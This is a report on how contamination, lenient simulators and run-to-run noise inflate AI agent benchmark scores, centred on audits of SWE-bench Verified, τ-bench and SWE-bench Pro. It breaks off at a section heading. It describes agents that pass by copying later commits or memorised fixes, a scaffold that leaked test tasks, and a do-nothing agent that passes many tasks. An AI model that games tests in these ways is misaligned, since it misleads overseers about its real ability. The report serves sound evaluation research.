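# Benchmark contamination and lenient simulators in the evaluation of AI agents

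## How an agent benchmark produces a score, and how the score can mislead

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps. At each step it calls a tool, runs code or talks to a user, then reads the result and chooses what to do next. An agent benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks with an automatic way of marking each attempt as passed or failed, and the agent's score is the share of attempts that pass. Developers report these scores when they announce new models. OpenAI has also used SWE-bench Verified, one of the best-known benchmarks, in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for judging how dangerous a model could be.

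A benchmark score can overstate an agent's skill. The agent may already have had the answers, or the simulated users and tools may have been easier to deal with than real ones. The developer may have run the test several times and published the best result. Researchers have measured leaked answers and run-to-run variation well, but the evidence on simulated users is mixed, and there is little on simulated tools.

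### The parts of an agent test

An agent that books flights might be given the task of moving a passenger to another flight, a request with a definite right result. The harness is the software around the agent that sets up the task, connects the agent to its tools, limits what the agent can reach and records every step. One complete attempt is a run, which a grader, usually a short program, marks as passed or failed. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, distinguishes what the agent says it did from the state it leaves behind. The agent may say that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

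Most tests of this kind cannot use a live airline and live passengers. Instead, a second language model, called a user simulator, is instructed to play the passenger. A tool simulator, which is a program or language model, replaces the airline's systems by inventing or replaying the responses a live service would give.

### SWE-bench and SWE-bench Verified

Much of the evidence about misleading scores comes from two benchmarks. One, SWE-bench, tests whether an agent can repair real software. In *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) started from about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) to 12 popular Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. They selected accepted changes that resolved a reported issue and modified the project's test files. Then they ran the tests before and after each change and kept only the changes that made at least one failing test pass, which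 left 2,294 tasks.

In each task, the agent gets the text of the issue, which averages 195 words, and the codebase as it stood before the repair, which averages 438,000 lines. It has to produce a patch, a file that lists the lines to change. The gold patch, the human-written code change that originally fixed the bug, edits about 33 lines on average. The agent doesn't see the gold patch or the tests. The grader applies the agent's patch, then runs tests that failed on the broken code and tests that already passed. The run succeeds only if all of them pass. Claude 2, the best model in the original experiments, resolved 1.96% of the tasks.

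Defects in the benchmark caused part of this low score. In one task, the hidden test required a warning with an exact wording that appeared nowhere in the issue. To remove such tasks, OpenAI hired 93 software developers to screen 1,699 of the benchmark's tasks (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). Three developers labelled each task, and OpenAI discarded every task in which any of the three saw a serious defect. This removed 68.3% of the sample. OpenAI assembled SWE-bench Verified from 500 of the remaining tasks, and GPT-4o scored 33.2% on it, against 16% on the original set.

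In the screening, the developers rated whether the tests would reject a correct patch, but they could report tests weak enough to accept a wrong patch only in an open comment field. Screening also could not change where the tasks came from. Jimenez and colleagues had pointed out that one could keep adding issues newer than a model's training data, but Verified is a fixed set. Brand and Denain (2025) found in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that half of its issues date from 2020 or earlier. OpenAI warned in 2024 that models trained on internet text had probably seen the tasks, and in 2026, after an audit, it stopped reporting scores on them.

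A score on SWE-bench Verified also depends on both the model and the harness. The scaffold, the part of the harness that gives the model its tools and prompts, can change the score substantially. Brand and Denain cite scores for GPT-4o of 23% with one scaffold and 33.2% with another. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports an analysis by the research organisation Epoch AI in which changing only the scaffold shifted the scores of two newer models, GPT-5 by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15.

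### τ-bench

The other benchmark, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025), tests conversation and rule-following in two simulated settings, an online shop with 115 tasks and an airline with 50. Each setting has a database of invented customers, tools for reading and changing the database, and a policy document with rules such as the airline's ban on changing basic economy tickets. The agent is given the policy and the tools. Only the user simulator, which was GPT-4 in the original version, is given the customer's instructions.

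In one retail task the simulator plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of the two, she prefers whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The conversation may take any course, but the task's authors wrote her instructions so that only one final state of the database is right: the shop has registered the return of the bottle and changed nothing else. When the simulator ends the conversation, the grader computes

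r = r_action × r_output

where r_action is 1 if the database matches the right final state exactly, and r_output is 1 if the agent's messages to the customer contain "54.04" and "41.64". Otherwise each is 0, so a miss on either fails the run.

Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a pass may be necessary but not sufficient for real success. If an agent issued the return without asking Mei Davis to confirm it, the agent would break the shop's policy and still pass. The tools are simulated too. They are Python functions that work on a made-up database instead of a shop's or an airline's real systems, and the same call on the same state always gives the same response. A leaderboard page hosted at Princeton University, *τ-bench (airline, original)*, warns of known grading or specification problems in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, has since released corrections.

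### Contamination and leniency

Suppose an agent is working on a bug from SWE-bench Verified in SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user reports that kernS, a function that turns text into a formula, crashes on the text "(2*x)/(x-1)". The agent is meant to pass by reading the code, finding the variable that is used before it has a value, and repairing the function, but it can also pass without doing any of this.

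The agent may write the fix from memory, since both SymPy and the repair are public. If the model's training data included the repair, the pass reflects training contamination, the presence of test tasks or their solutions in the training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) compares this to giving students the questions and answers before an exam. The students may not remember every answer, but they will do better than those who never saw the material.

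The agent may also look up the fix. If the harness leaves the project's later history on the disk, the agent can find the commit (a saved version of the code) in which a maintainer repaired kernS, and copy it. This is run-time contamination, in which the agent finds the solution during the test, in its files or on the web. Hamin and Edelman call it solution contamination in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a post for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) grades web leaks by how much they reveal, from search results that show only a benchmark's name, to pages with context about the question, to pages with both the question and its answer. The scaffold can also contain a leak. In December 2025, the maintainers of the *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard withdrew one agent's results because its scaffold included tasks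 from the test set among its worked examples.

The agent may also write a bad patch that passes the tests. The check that SymPy's maintainers added for this bug covers only the expression in the bug report. A patch that returned the right formula for that expression and nonsense for similar ones would pass the task unless an older test caught the error. A maintainer who read the patch would reject it, so the grader is lenient. Leniency is the degree to which a simulator or grader lets an agent succeed where its real counterpart would not.

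Each of these counts as a pass in the results table, but the difference appears when somebody puts the agent to work. Remembering old repairs does not help with a bug that appeared last week, and there is no later commit to copy until somebody has fixed the bug. The bad patch does not even fix kernS. A look-up appears in the record of the run, but recall may not, and somebody has to read the patch or write better tests to discover a weak test. NIST, the US standards institute, holds that a measurement's validity depends on whether the model violated the evaluator's intent, not on whether it meant to.

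Weak tests do let wrong patches pass. *SWE-ABS* (2026) distinguishes tests that never run the code a patch affects from tests that run it but accept behaviour that is only superficially right. *UTBoost* (2025) generated additional tests and found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified whose original tests were insufficient. Of 584 patches that had passed those tasks, 92 (15.7%) were wrong. Those tasks make up about a twentieth of the benchmark, so the effect on a typical overall score is small. It can still matter for rankings, where adjacent agents may differ by only a few tasks.

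τ-bench has a stranger case. Some of its requests are impossible on purpose, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the right final state is then an untouched database. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tried an agent that returned empty responses and did nothing else. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o.

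Leniency in a user simulator is harder to define, because there is no single correct way for a customer to behave. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) calls the conditions that a lenient simulator creates "easy mode". The simulated customer cooperates at every turn, gives all the details at the start and does not push back when the agent makes a mistake. An agent that never learned to ask clarifying questions can do well with such a customer.

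### Bias and noise

Contamination and leniency bias the score, which means they push it in the same direction, upward, on every run. Bias can also lower a score. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". After Anthropic fixed such faults and switched to a less restrictive scaffold, the model scored 95%.

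Noise is the variation in results between runs of the same agent. A language model picks its words partly at random, and one early choice can change the course of a long task, so the agent may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. The standard measure that allows for this is pass@1, the average chance that a single run of a task passes. If the agent attempts a task n times and passes c times, the estimate for that task is c/n, and the benchmark's pass@1 is the mean of these fractions over all tasks. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs passes, and pass^k is the chance that all k do. An agent with an even chance on every task has a pass@1 of 50% and a pass@5 of about 97%, so readers need to know which of the two an announcement gives.

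Averaging over more runs reduces the noise in pass@1 but does not change the bias. However, if a developer publishes only the best of several runs, the noise can bias the published score upward.

A result is brittle if the score changes markedly when the tasks, users, tools, inputs or run change in ways that should not matter. Brittleness is easier to look for than bias because evaluators can find it by changing something and testing again, without knowing the agent's true ability, which they would need to measure bias directly.

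### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A benchmark has 100 tasks. In each, a simulated customer reports a fault in a program, and the agent has to question the customer and repair the code. Over ten runs, Agent A passes 70 tasks on average, with a low of 66 and a high of 74.

The training data for Agent A's model included the fixes for 20 of those 70 tasks. Agent A would have passed 8 of the 20 anyway, so memorization accounts for 12 passes. In another 15 passes, the simulated customer gave a detail, such as the version of the program, that a real customer would have left out. The agent would have asked for it in 7 cases and guessed wrongly in the other 8. On new tasks of the same difficulty with real customers, Agent A would pass about 70 − 12 − 8 = 50. Agent B has a lower score, but its model's training data didn't include the fixes.

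| Invented numbers, out of 100 tasks | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average passes per run | 70 | 62 |
| Passes that depended on a remembered fix | 12 | 0 |
| Passes that depended on the over-helpful customer | 8 | 6 |
| Expected passes on new tasks with real customers | 50 | 56 |

The benchmark ranks the agents in the wrong order. Averaging a thousand runs would not correct the ranking, because Agent A's average would still be near 70. If its developer published only the best run, the reported score would be 74, including 20 points of bias from memorization and the lenient simulated customer and 4 points of luck.

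In practice, nobody has the information in the two middle rows of the table, because it describes what the agent would have done under other conditions. Evaluators can estimate it only by creating those conditions, and they have four main safeguards for doing so. Held-out tasks are kept from developers or created after the model's training, so the model cannot have learned them in advance. Real tool responses, which come from the live service, replace invented ones. Adversarial inputs, such as awkwardly rephrased requests, failing tools or misleading text planted where the agent will read it, test whether the agent still succeeds under less favorable conditions. Repeated runs replace a single published number with an average and a spread.

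## SWE-bench Verified: coding tasks that models had seen in training

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI audited the benchmark in February 2026 to learn whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks. It found leaked answers and faulty tests, and the faulty tests made the leaked answers more useful.

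### What the models could recite

OpenAI used GPT-5 to test whether GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had seen the tasks in training. For each task, GPT-5 received the ID, description, gold patch and tests, and had up to 15 turns to get the same information out of the target model. It could reword its questions, change the target's general instructions or write the opening words of the target's answer. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new, task-specific detail the target had produced, from "none" to "strong". Because GPT-5 had the answers and could have given them away, a second judge checked the strong cases for hints that revealed too much. OpenAI's staff then reviewed the transcripts they published.

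All three models reproduced gold patches or task text for some tasks, and Gemini's published transcript is the clearest evidence. GPT-5 gave Gemini only the ID of a task from Django, a Python framework for building websites. Gemini returned a summary of the issue, the corrected pattern for valid usernames and the line numbers of the change, which can't be worked out from the ID.

For another Django task, GPT-5.2 received the hint that a login function should not query the database when the username is missing. It named the file and the function and wrote the new condition, including a check for a missing password that the hint did not mention. However, it put the condition a few lines too early, above the code that looks for the username under other labels, so its version would reject valid logins that supply an email address instead of a username. OpenAI nevertheless calls this the exact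 gold patch.

Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and four lines of code from Astropy, an astronomy library, word for word. The fix was to delete those lines, so they were in the broken code that every agent gets to read, and GPT-5's question had already described what the fix did. This transcript is good evidence that Claude knew the file, but weaker evidence that it knew the fix.

OpenAI did not publish how many of the 500 tasks each model could recall. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) counted this for other models in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. Human experts showed a model each issue piece by piece, without any code, and checked its replies for details that the prompt had not contained. Every model tested gave clear signs of recall on more than 65% of the tasks and produced patch code or details of the tests on more than 18%. The larger figure includes tasks where the model only named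 the file or function at fault, which a programmer who knows the project could sometimes do too.

### A parameter that the task never mentioned

OpenAI had first noticed the problem in its own model, when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, django-14725, asks for a way to stop a group of web forms from creating new database records. A programmer could add an on/off setting with any name, but the hidden tests use the name that Django's maintainers chose, `edit_only`, which the task does not mention. If an agent picks a different name, Python reports an unknown argument and the run fails, even if the new code otherwise works.

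GPT-5.2 picked the right one. In its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, it recalled an `edit_only` parameter "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2". It noted that it was working on a development version of 4.1, so the parameter might not exist yet, and decided to add it because hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

OpenAI traces this knowledge to Django's release notes, which list the changes in each version. So a model can benefit from training contamination without having seen the gold patch, because any later document that describes the fix may contain the missing detail.

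### How flawed tests reward memory

The `edit_only` task is one of many with this kind of fault. OpenAI had at least six software engineers examine each of the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. Another team checked every fault the engineers reported. OpenAI found material flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of these tasks.

The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the 138 tasks, was tests that a solution could pass only if it was written in one particular way. In a task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the test file imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions. An agent that solves the problem without a function of that name fails as soon as the test file loads. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the task did not request. One SymPy task comes from a code change that fixed three faults in the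 same function, and the tests check all three fixes even though the description mentions only one fault. A further 5.1% had other problems.

An agent that works only from the issue will usually fail such a task even if its repair is good, but one that has memorized the original fix can supply the expected name or repair the two faults that the issue doesn't mention. The flaws therefore lower scores almost only for agents without prior knowledge. OpenAI reports evidence that, for this reason, models were more likely to pass tasks they had seen in training.

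The 59.4% of the 138 tasks amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark. That is well above the earlier estimate of a 5–10% error rate given in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page on its own runs of the benchmark. An agent that failed those 82 tasks and passed every other one would score 83.6%, less than three points above the record at the time of the audit. The 31 nearly impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved make up 6.2 points of its score. The model may not have solved all of them from memory, since an agent can sometimes guess a name from a project's naming conventions, and OpenAI published the model's reasoning for only one.

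OpenAI selected the 138 tasks it audited based on o3's failures, so the 59.4% figure cannot be applied to the whole benchmark. The audit may also have missed some of the worst cases. If o3 had memorized the fix for a task with a flawed test, it would have passed that task every time, and OpenAI would not have audited it. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but later estimated that about 30% of Pro's tasks are also broken.

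### Finding the buggy file without seeing the code

A model that can recite a patch when asked may still solve the task without relying on memory when it has the code. Two groups of researchers tested for memorization indirectly. They gave models too little information to work out part of a task, then compared the results on Verified with results on similar tasks from elsewhere.

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) asked ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic to name the file that needed changing, given the project's name and the text of an issue but no code or list of files. An answer counted only if the path exactly matched a file in the gold patch. OpenAI's o3 scored highest on Verified, at 76%. A high score alone would be weak evidence that a model had seen the tasks in training, because a good issue often points to the right part of a project. Liang and colleagues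 therefore ran the same test on three other sets of Python issues.

| Where the issues came from | Correct file, range across models |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (500 issues) | 60–76% |
| Original SWE-bench, outside Verified (200) | 57–71% |
| Newer issues from the same 12 projects (217) | 50–68% |
| Seven other popular projects (245) | below 53% |

Liang and colleagues also removed a file's edited functions and had the models write them again from the issue, the function names and the rest of the file. They then measured what share of the five-token sequences in the result also appeared in the repaired code (a token is a word or a fragment of one). The highest overlap was 34.9% on Verified, 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects and 13.9% on other popular projects. Because a repair leaves most of a function unchanged, a model could score well here from memory of the broken version.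 To test more directly whether a model had seen the fix itself, they subtracted the overlap with the broken code from the overlap with the repaired code. The differences were small. On Verified, the Claude models' output was closer to the repaired code by a few percentage points, and the output of OpenAI's models was closer to it by less than two. On the newer issues, the output of all but two models was closer to the broken code.

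Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2026), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, tested Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet on the same task of locating the fault. For comparison, they used 500 issues from five Python projects in BeetleBox, a collection of bugs, and 159 issues from SWE-rebench, a benchmark that keeps adding recent tasks. They let the models name several files and scored each answer on whether it included every file that the real fix edited and whether it included at least one.

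| Issue text only, Claude 3.5 / 3.7 | Every edited file | At least one |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 65% / 63% | 73% / 71% |
| BeetleBox | 12% / 12% | 43% / 45% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 17% / 19% | 35% / 39% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 12% / 8% | 34% / 30% |

Prathifkumar and colleagues report that the models did 3 times better on Verified and 6 times better at finding edited files, but both figures measure how well the models found every edited file from the issue text alone. The figure of 6 compares Verified with BeetleBox, though the table gives a ratio nearer 5.3. The figure of 3 compares Verified with SWE-rebench, and it fits the January issues but is too low for the September ones. If finding one correct file is enough, the advantage shrinks to between 1.6 and 2.4 times.

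The number of files each repair edits probably explains much of that difference. When Claude 3.5 found at least one correct file, it found all of them in 89% of cases on Verified and 28% on BeetleBox. One would expect this gap if most repairs in Verified edit a single file and many in BeetleBox edit several. Prathifkumar and colleagues did not report how many files the repairs edit, so the measure that requires only one correct file is the safer comparison.

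### Famous projects and easier tasks

Models might name files in Django and Astropy correctly because they have read a great deal about these well-known projects. But they did worse on seven other projects, including NumPy, pandas and PyTorch, which are at least as famous. This suggests that fame alone does not explain the difference. However, Liang and colleagues did not report how many files the seven projects have, and the models may have done worse there because bigger projects have more files to choose from.

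Newer issues from the same 12 projects make a better control, since the project, its size and most of its layout stay the same. On these issues, the top of the range falls from 76% to 68% and the bottom from 60% to 50%. General knowledge of the projects does not easily explain this gap of 8 to 10 points, but a larger part of the advantage over other projects seems to come from knowing the 12 projects well. The measured gap may be too small, because many of the newer issues appeared after SWE-bench's creation but perhaps before the latest models were trained. It may also be too large if other issues concern files that did not exist during training.

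Models could also score higher on Verified because its tasks are easier. Brand and Denain describe them as mostly simple bug fixes. Liang and colleagues addressed one version of this concern by excluding every issue that contained a file path or an import statement, 27% of Verified, and the ranking of the sets stayed the same. Prathifkumar and colleagues ran a test that addresses it more fully, although they ran it for another purpose. When they added a list of the project's files to the prompt, Claude 3.5 found at least one correct file for 84% of Verified issues and 87% of the January issues from SWE-rebench, so the January issues were no harder when the model could see the file names. Without the list, it found one for 73% of Verified issues and only 35% of the January issues, so it must have already known file names from Verified. The BeetleBox issues do look harder in themselves, since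 Claude 3.5 found a correct file for 69% of them with the list.

Together, these controls make it hard to explain the gap by fame or difficulty alone. They do not show that the models had memorized the fix for every task whose files they could name. A model can know which file contains Django's form code and still have to work out what is wrong with it.

### Other ways to detect training contamination

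Outside researchers usually have to infer what a model was trained on, because developers rarely tell them. The simplest method is to compare the model's code with the original repair. Liang and colleagues gave eight models the lines before each repaired passage and asked them to continue the code. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one passage exactly in 31.6% of the Verified tasks, and o3-mini in 11.7%. However, some repairs are a single short line that a good programmer might write without having seen it, and Liang and colleagues did not repeat this test on newer tasks.

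Longer matches are more telling. In *E2E-SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build whole programs from a specification, the measure of memorization is

containment = |G ∩ R| / |G|

where G is the collection of all 12-token sequences in the agent's code and R the same for the original project. Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 each went above 50% on 24 to 30 of the 186 tasks. Eight other models never did.

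Low overlap does not show that a model is uncontaminated, because the model may have learned how a repair works during training and written it differently. *SWE Atlas* (2026) checks overlap on its own refactoring tasks, which restructure code without changing what it does. The agents' patches were far from verbatim copies, but the paper acknowledges that this does not rule out contamination. It also notes that Anthropic screened SWE-bench Verified for signs of memorization when it released Claude Opus 4.7, and excluded the flagged tasks from its headline numbers.

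*Cross-Context Verification* (2026) treats identical patches across several separate sessions as a sign that a model is recalling the solution. A model that solves the problem afresh each time should produce somewhat different patches. But a one-line bug may have only one sensible fix, so a model could produce the same patch every time without having seen it before.

Other methods of detecting contamination use the probabilities that a model assigns to each token, on the theory that these are higher for text from its training data. Most companies do not release enough of these probabilities for their commercial models. In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) tested four such methods on open models whose training data they could inspect. The methods did little better than guessing on Verified, because the code can be nearly identical before and after a fix. In one task, the repair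 to an Astropy function changes a single value, from `1` to `right`, and the methods gave both versions almost the same score.

Wu and colleagues built their own detector around dates and public code. It begins by testing whether a model has seen a project at all. They look for code that recurs within the project, cut it off before a word that is rare elsewhere and hard to guess, and see whether the model can supply that word. If a model gets such a word right with probability P₀ in projects it has never seen, the chance of k or more hits in n attempts is

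p = Σ (from i = k to n) C(n, i) · P₀^i · (1 − P₀)^(n−i)

For Python, a P₀ of about 0.08 worked best. A small p means that the model has probably seen the project. The detector then checks the last version of the project before the model's training cutoff and marks the task as contaminated if the repair is still in the code.

On the open models, this method separated contaminated from clean tasks far better than the probability methods did. But its second step shows only that the answer was probably in the training data. For example, 78.9% of Verified's patches were in The Stack v2, a large public collection of code. The step doesn't query the model, so it can't show whether the model remembers the answer.

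### How many points come from memory

None of these studies measures how many points of a Verified score come from memory. Counting the tasks a model recalls does not give that number, because the model may remember a repair it could also have worked out, or remember it too vaguely to use. Wu and colleagues examined 30 tasks that the top ten agents on the leaderboard failed even though the repair had probably been in their training data. In 16 of them, the agents changed the wrong part of the code. Measuring the effect of memory directly would require training two versions of the same model, one with the repairs and one without, which outside researchers cannot do for a commercial model.

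Wu and colleagues removed the tasks that their detector marked as contaminated and recalculated the scores of the ten best agents. The scores fell by 4 to 8 percentage points, or 5.2% to 11.8% of their original values. For example, an agent built on Claude 4 Opus solved 366 of the original 500 tasks (73.2%) and 116 of the 174 that remained (66.7%).

However, the remaining tasks are harder. Tasks that would take a programmer one to four hours make up 14% of the reduced set, compared with 8% of Verified. Weighting the agent's success rates on the reduced set by the original mix of difficulties gives a score of 69.6%, which shrinks the fall from 6.5 points to 3.6. Wu and colleagues also found that contamination matters most on the one-to-four-hour tasks, where all ten agents lost more than 20% of their original success rate. Only 25 such tasks remained for this agent, so its loss amounts to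 about three tasks.

The detector can also miss contamination. Most repairs in Verified are older than the models, so a "clean" task is usually one whose repair the project later removed or rewrote. The model may still have been trained on an older copy that contains the repair, or on release notes that describe it, as GPT-5.2 was with `edit_only`.

Wu and colleagues found that the loss was much greater for older models. The best agent built on GPT-4 lost 42.5% of its original rate, while the leading agent of 2025 lost 5.2%. Over a shorter period, Liang and colleagues found that exact recitation rose from 12.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 31.6% for Claude 4 Opus. The two findings are compatible if newer models have memorized more repairs but rely on them less to solve the tasks.

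Chen and colleagues kept the same tasks but disguised the projects. They reworded the issue, renamed the project's own files, classes and functions (the class `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`), shuffled the order of definitions and rewrote the code around the bug. After shuffling or rewriting, they ran the tests to confirm that the bug was still there and everything else still worked. With all these changes, pass@1 fell from 44.6% to 36.2% for GPT-5.1, from 46.8% to 35.6% for GPT-5.4-mini and from 72.8% to 66.8% for DeepSeek-v4-Flash. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite fell the most, by 14.4 points, but they ran it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage.

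Rewording the issue alone made almost no difference, while renaming alone lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points. The agents spent most of their extra effort finding their way around the code. In one Django task, an agent took 37 steps with the original names and 217 with the new ones, and arrived at the same patch. These changes therefore remove familiarity with the whole project as well as memory of the fix. Some of that familiarity is useful outside the test, for example to someone who uses an agent to work on Django, though not to a company with private code.

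New names might also make a task harder for everybody, since "query" tells a programmer something about a database class and "ledger" may mislead. To check this, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks from SWE-rebench that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model passed 19 of them (17.27%) with the disguise and the same number without it. If its pass rate had fallen in the same proportion as on Verified, it would have passed four or five fewer. The result favours familiarity as the explanation, but it is based on a small number of passes by a single model.

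## SWE-bench Pro: what held-out tasks protect against

Held-out tasks are meant to test a model on problems it has never seen, so that evaluators do not have to work out what it has memorized. Tasks can be held out in several ways, which protect against different things. If the evaluator keeps the tasks secret, developers cannot tune an agent to them, but the model may still have been trained on the underlying code and repairs. If every task is newer than the model's training data, that data cannot include the repairs, but the model may still be very familiar with the project, as many models are with Django. If the tasks come from projects or kinds of work that are new to both the model and its developers, that familiarity doesn't help much.

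### How different the held-out tasks must be

In *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues argue that tuning an agent to the test tasks is a more serious problem than training contamination. A model may not retain an answer it saw in training, but a programmer can write the answer directly into the agent's code. Many agent benchmarks have only a few hundred tasks, so an agent that looked up each answer in a stored table could score 100%. Such a table would be easy to spot, but other kinds of tuning are harder to notice.

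In 2024, STeP was the top agent on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on copies of websites such as Reddit and GitLab. It scored 35.8%, over 10 points more than the next agent. STeP's developers had written fixed procedures for particular tasks in the benchmark. To open a user's profile on the Reddit copy, for example, STeP added "/user/" and the user's name to the site's address. This procedure stops working if the site changes its addresses, and a long task may need dozens of such procedures. If each of 30 procedures had a 1% chance of failing, all of them would work only 74% of the time.

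Kapoor and colleagues note that STeP's developers wanted procedures for tasks known in advance, so the design suited their purpose. But the score could mislead a company that wanted an agent for other websites. Held-out tasks on new websites would have exposed the problem, because none of the fixed procedures would have worked there.

"AI Agents That Matter" argues that the more general an agent is meant to be, the more its held-out tasks should differ from the tasks available to its developers. The paper sorts 17 agent benchmarks by how general an ability each was meant to measure, and checks whether each held out the right kind of material.

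| What the benchmark is meant to measure | What it should hold out | Benchmarks that did |
|---|---|---|
| One task under fixed conditions, such as school maths problems | New examples of the same kind | 1 of 1 |
| One task under changing conditions, such as booking flights on a site that may be redesigned | Examples from changed conditions | 3 of 6 |
| Any task in one domain, such as web browsing | Whole tasks | 1 of 8 |
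| Tasks in any domain | Whole domains | 0 of 2 |

Only 5 of the 17 benchmarks had a suitable held-out set, even though Kapoor and colleagues also counted sets that developers had only announced. Seven had no held-out set and no stated plan for one. These counts are from July 2024 and involve some guesswork, because many developers had not made clear how general they meant their benchmark to be.

### The three parts of SWE-bench Pro

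Kapoor and colleagues class repairing GitHub issues as one task under changing conditions. By their rule, a coding benchmark should hold out issues that differ from the familiar ones, such as issues from other kinds of projects. Deng, Da and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, describe such a benchmark in *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025). They divided its 1,865 tasks into three parts.

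| Part | Tasks | Source of the code | Who can see the tasks | Scores published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source projects | Anyone | Yes |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source projects | Scale | No |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 private codebases from startups | Scale | Yes |

All the open-source projects have copyleft licences, such as the GPL, which require anyone who distributes a changed version of the code to release its source code under the same terms. Deng and colleagues expect AI companies to leave such code out of their training data for legal reasons, but no technical barrier prevents a company from including it.

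The held-out part mirrors the public part so that Scale can later check for tuning. If an agent does much better on the public tasks than on the held-out ones, its developers probably tuned it to the public tasks. The comparison would not reveal training contamination, however, because the code in both parts is public, and only the commercial part uses private code.

Morph, a company that sells access to coding models, reports that in September 2026 a submitter asked Scale not to publish a result of 570 out of 731 public tasks (78%). The submitter said that seven of the patches had been written after earlier failures on the same tasks, and that 371 of the results contained traces of later versions of the projects or of public tests. A run on the held-out tasks would help show how much of the 78% carries over to tasks that nobody had practised on.

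The tasks are also larger than those in the original SWE-bench. The average gold patch changes 107.4 lines in 4.1 files, compared with about 33 lines in the older benchmark. To avoid hidden requirements like the `edit_only` parameter, Scale's annotators rewrote each issue, listed the behaviour the tests check and, where necessary, gave the names of the functions and classes the tests use. When Deng and colleagues removed the lists and names, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. They attribute the fall to tests that reject valid solutions. The agents also had less detail about what to build, which may explain some of the fall.

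### Why scores are lower on private code

Every model that Deng and colleagues tested on both the public and the commercial tasks did worse on the commercial ones.

| Model | Public | Commercial |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 25.9% | 15.7% |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning effort | 23.3% | 14.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 13.5% | 10.1% |
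| GPT-4o | 4.9% | 3.6% |

According to Scale AI's notes on reproducing the results, the agents in these experiments were limited to $2 and 50 turns per task. Some published comparisons show much larger gaps because they mix results from runs with different limits. Morph's table, for example, lists Claude Sonnet 4 at 42.7% on the public tasks and 9.1% on the commercial ones, but the 42.7% comes from a later run with no cost limit and up to 250 turns. When the same limits apply to both sets of tasks, the gap is 8.5 points instead of 33.6.

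With only 276 commercial tasks, chance alone could produce a gap of about five points. Of the five models, only GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 fell by more than that. Morph lists four newer models that Scale ran on both parts with the same scaffold. Their scores also fell, by between 4.8 points (Claude Opus 4.6, from 51.9% to 47.1%) and 15.7 points (GPT-5.4, from 59.1% to 43.4%).

Scale AI has offered two explanations for why models score lower on the private tasks than on the public ones. Its post announcing the benchmark, *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), presents the private scores as a more realistic measure of how well models generalize to unseen code, which suggests that familiarity raises the public scores. Deng and colleagues instead mention the difficulty of navigating a company's codebase, which would lower the private scores even if no model had seen any of the public code.

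The published results are not enough to separate these explanations. Even within the public part, every model scored below 10% on some projects, while some models passed more than half of the tasks on others. A gap of 5 to 10 points between one group of 11 projects and another group of 18 could therefore come from the choice of projects. Deng and colleagues analyzed only the public tasks in detail, to avoid leaking the private ones, so outsiders cannot compare the two parts by programming language or size of repair.

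Some models' scores also fell more than others'. Claude Opus 4.1's score on the commercial tasks was 78% of its public score, while Claude Sonnet 4's was 52%. These differences could arise because some models had memorized more of the public code, or because some were better at the languages the startups use. A better test of memorization would compare older and newer issues from the same 11 public projects, as Liang and colleagues did for SWE-bench Verified.

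### Whether the licences kept the code out

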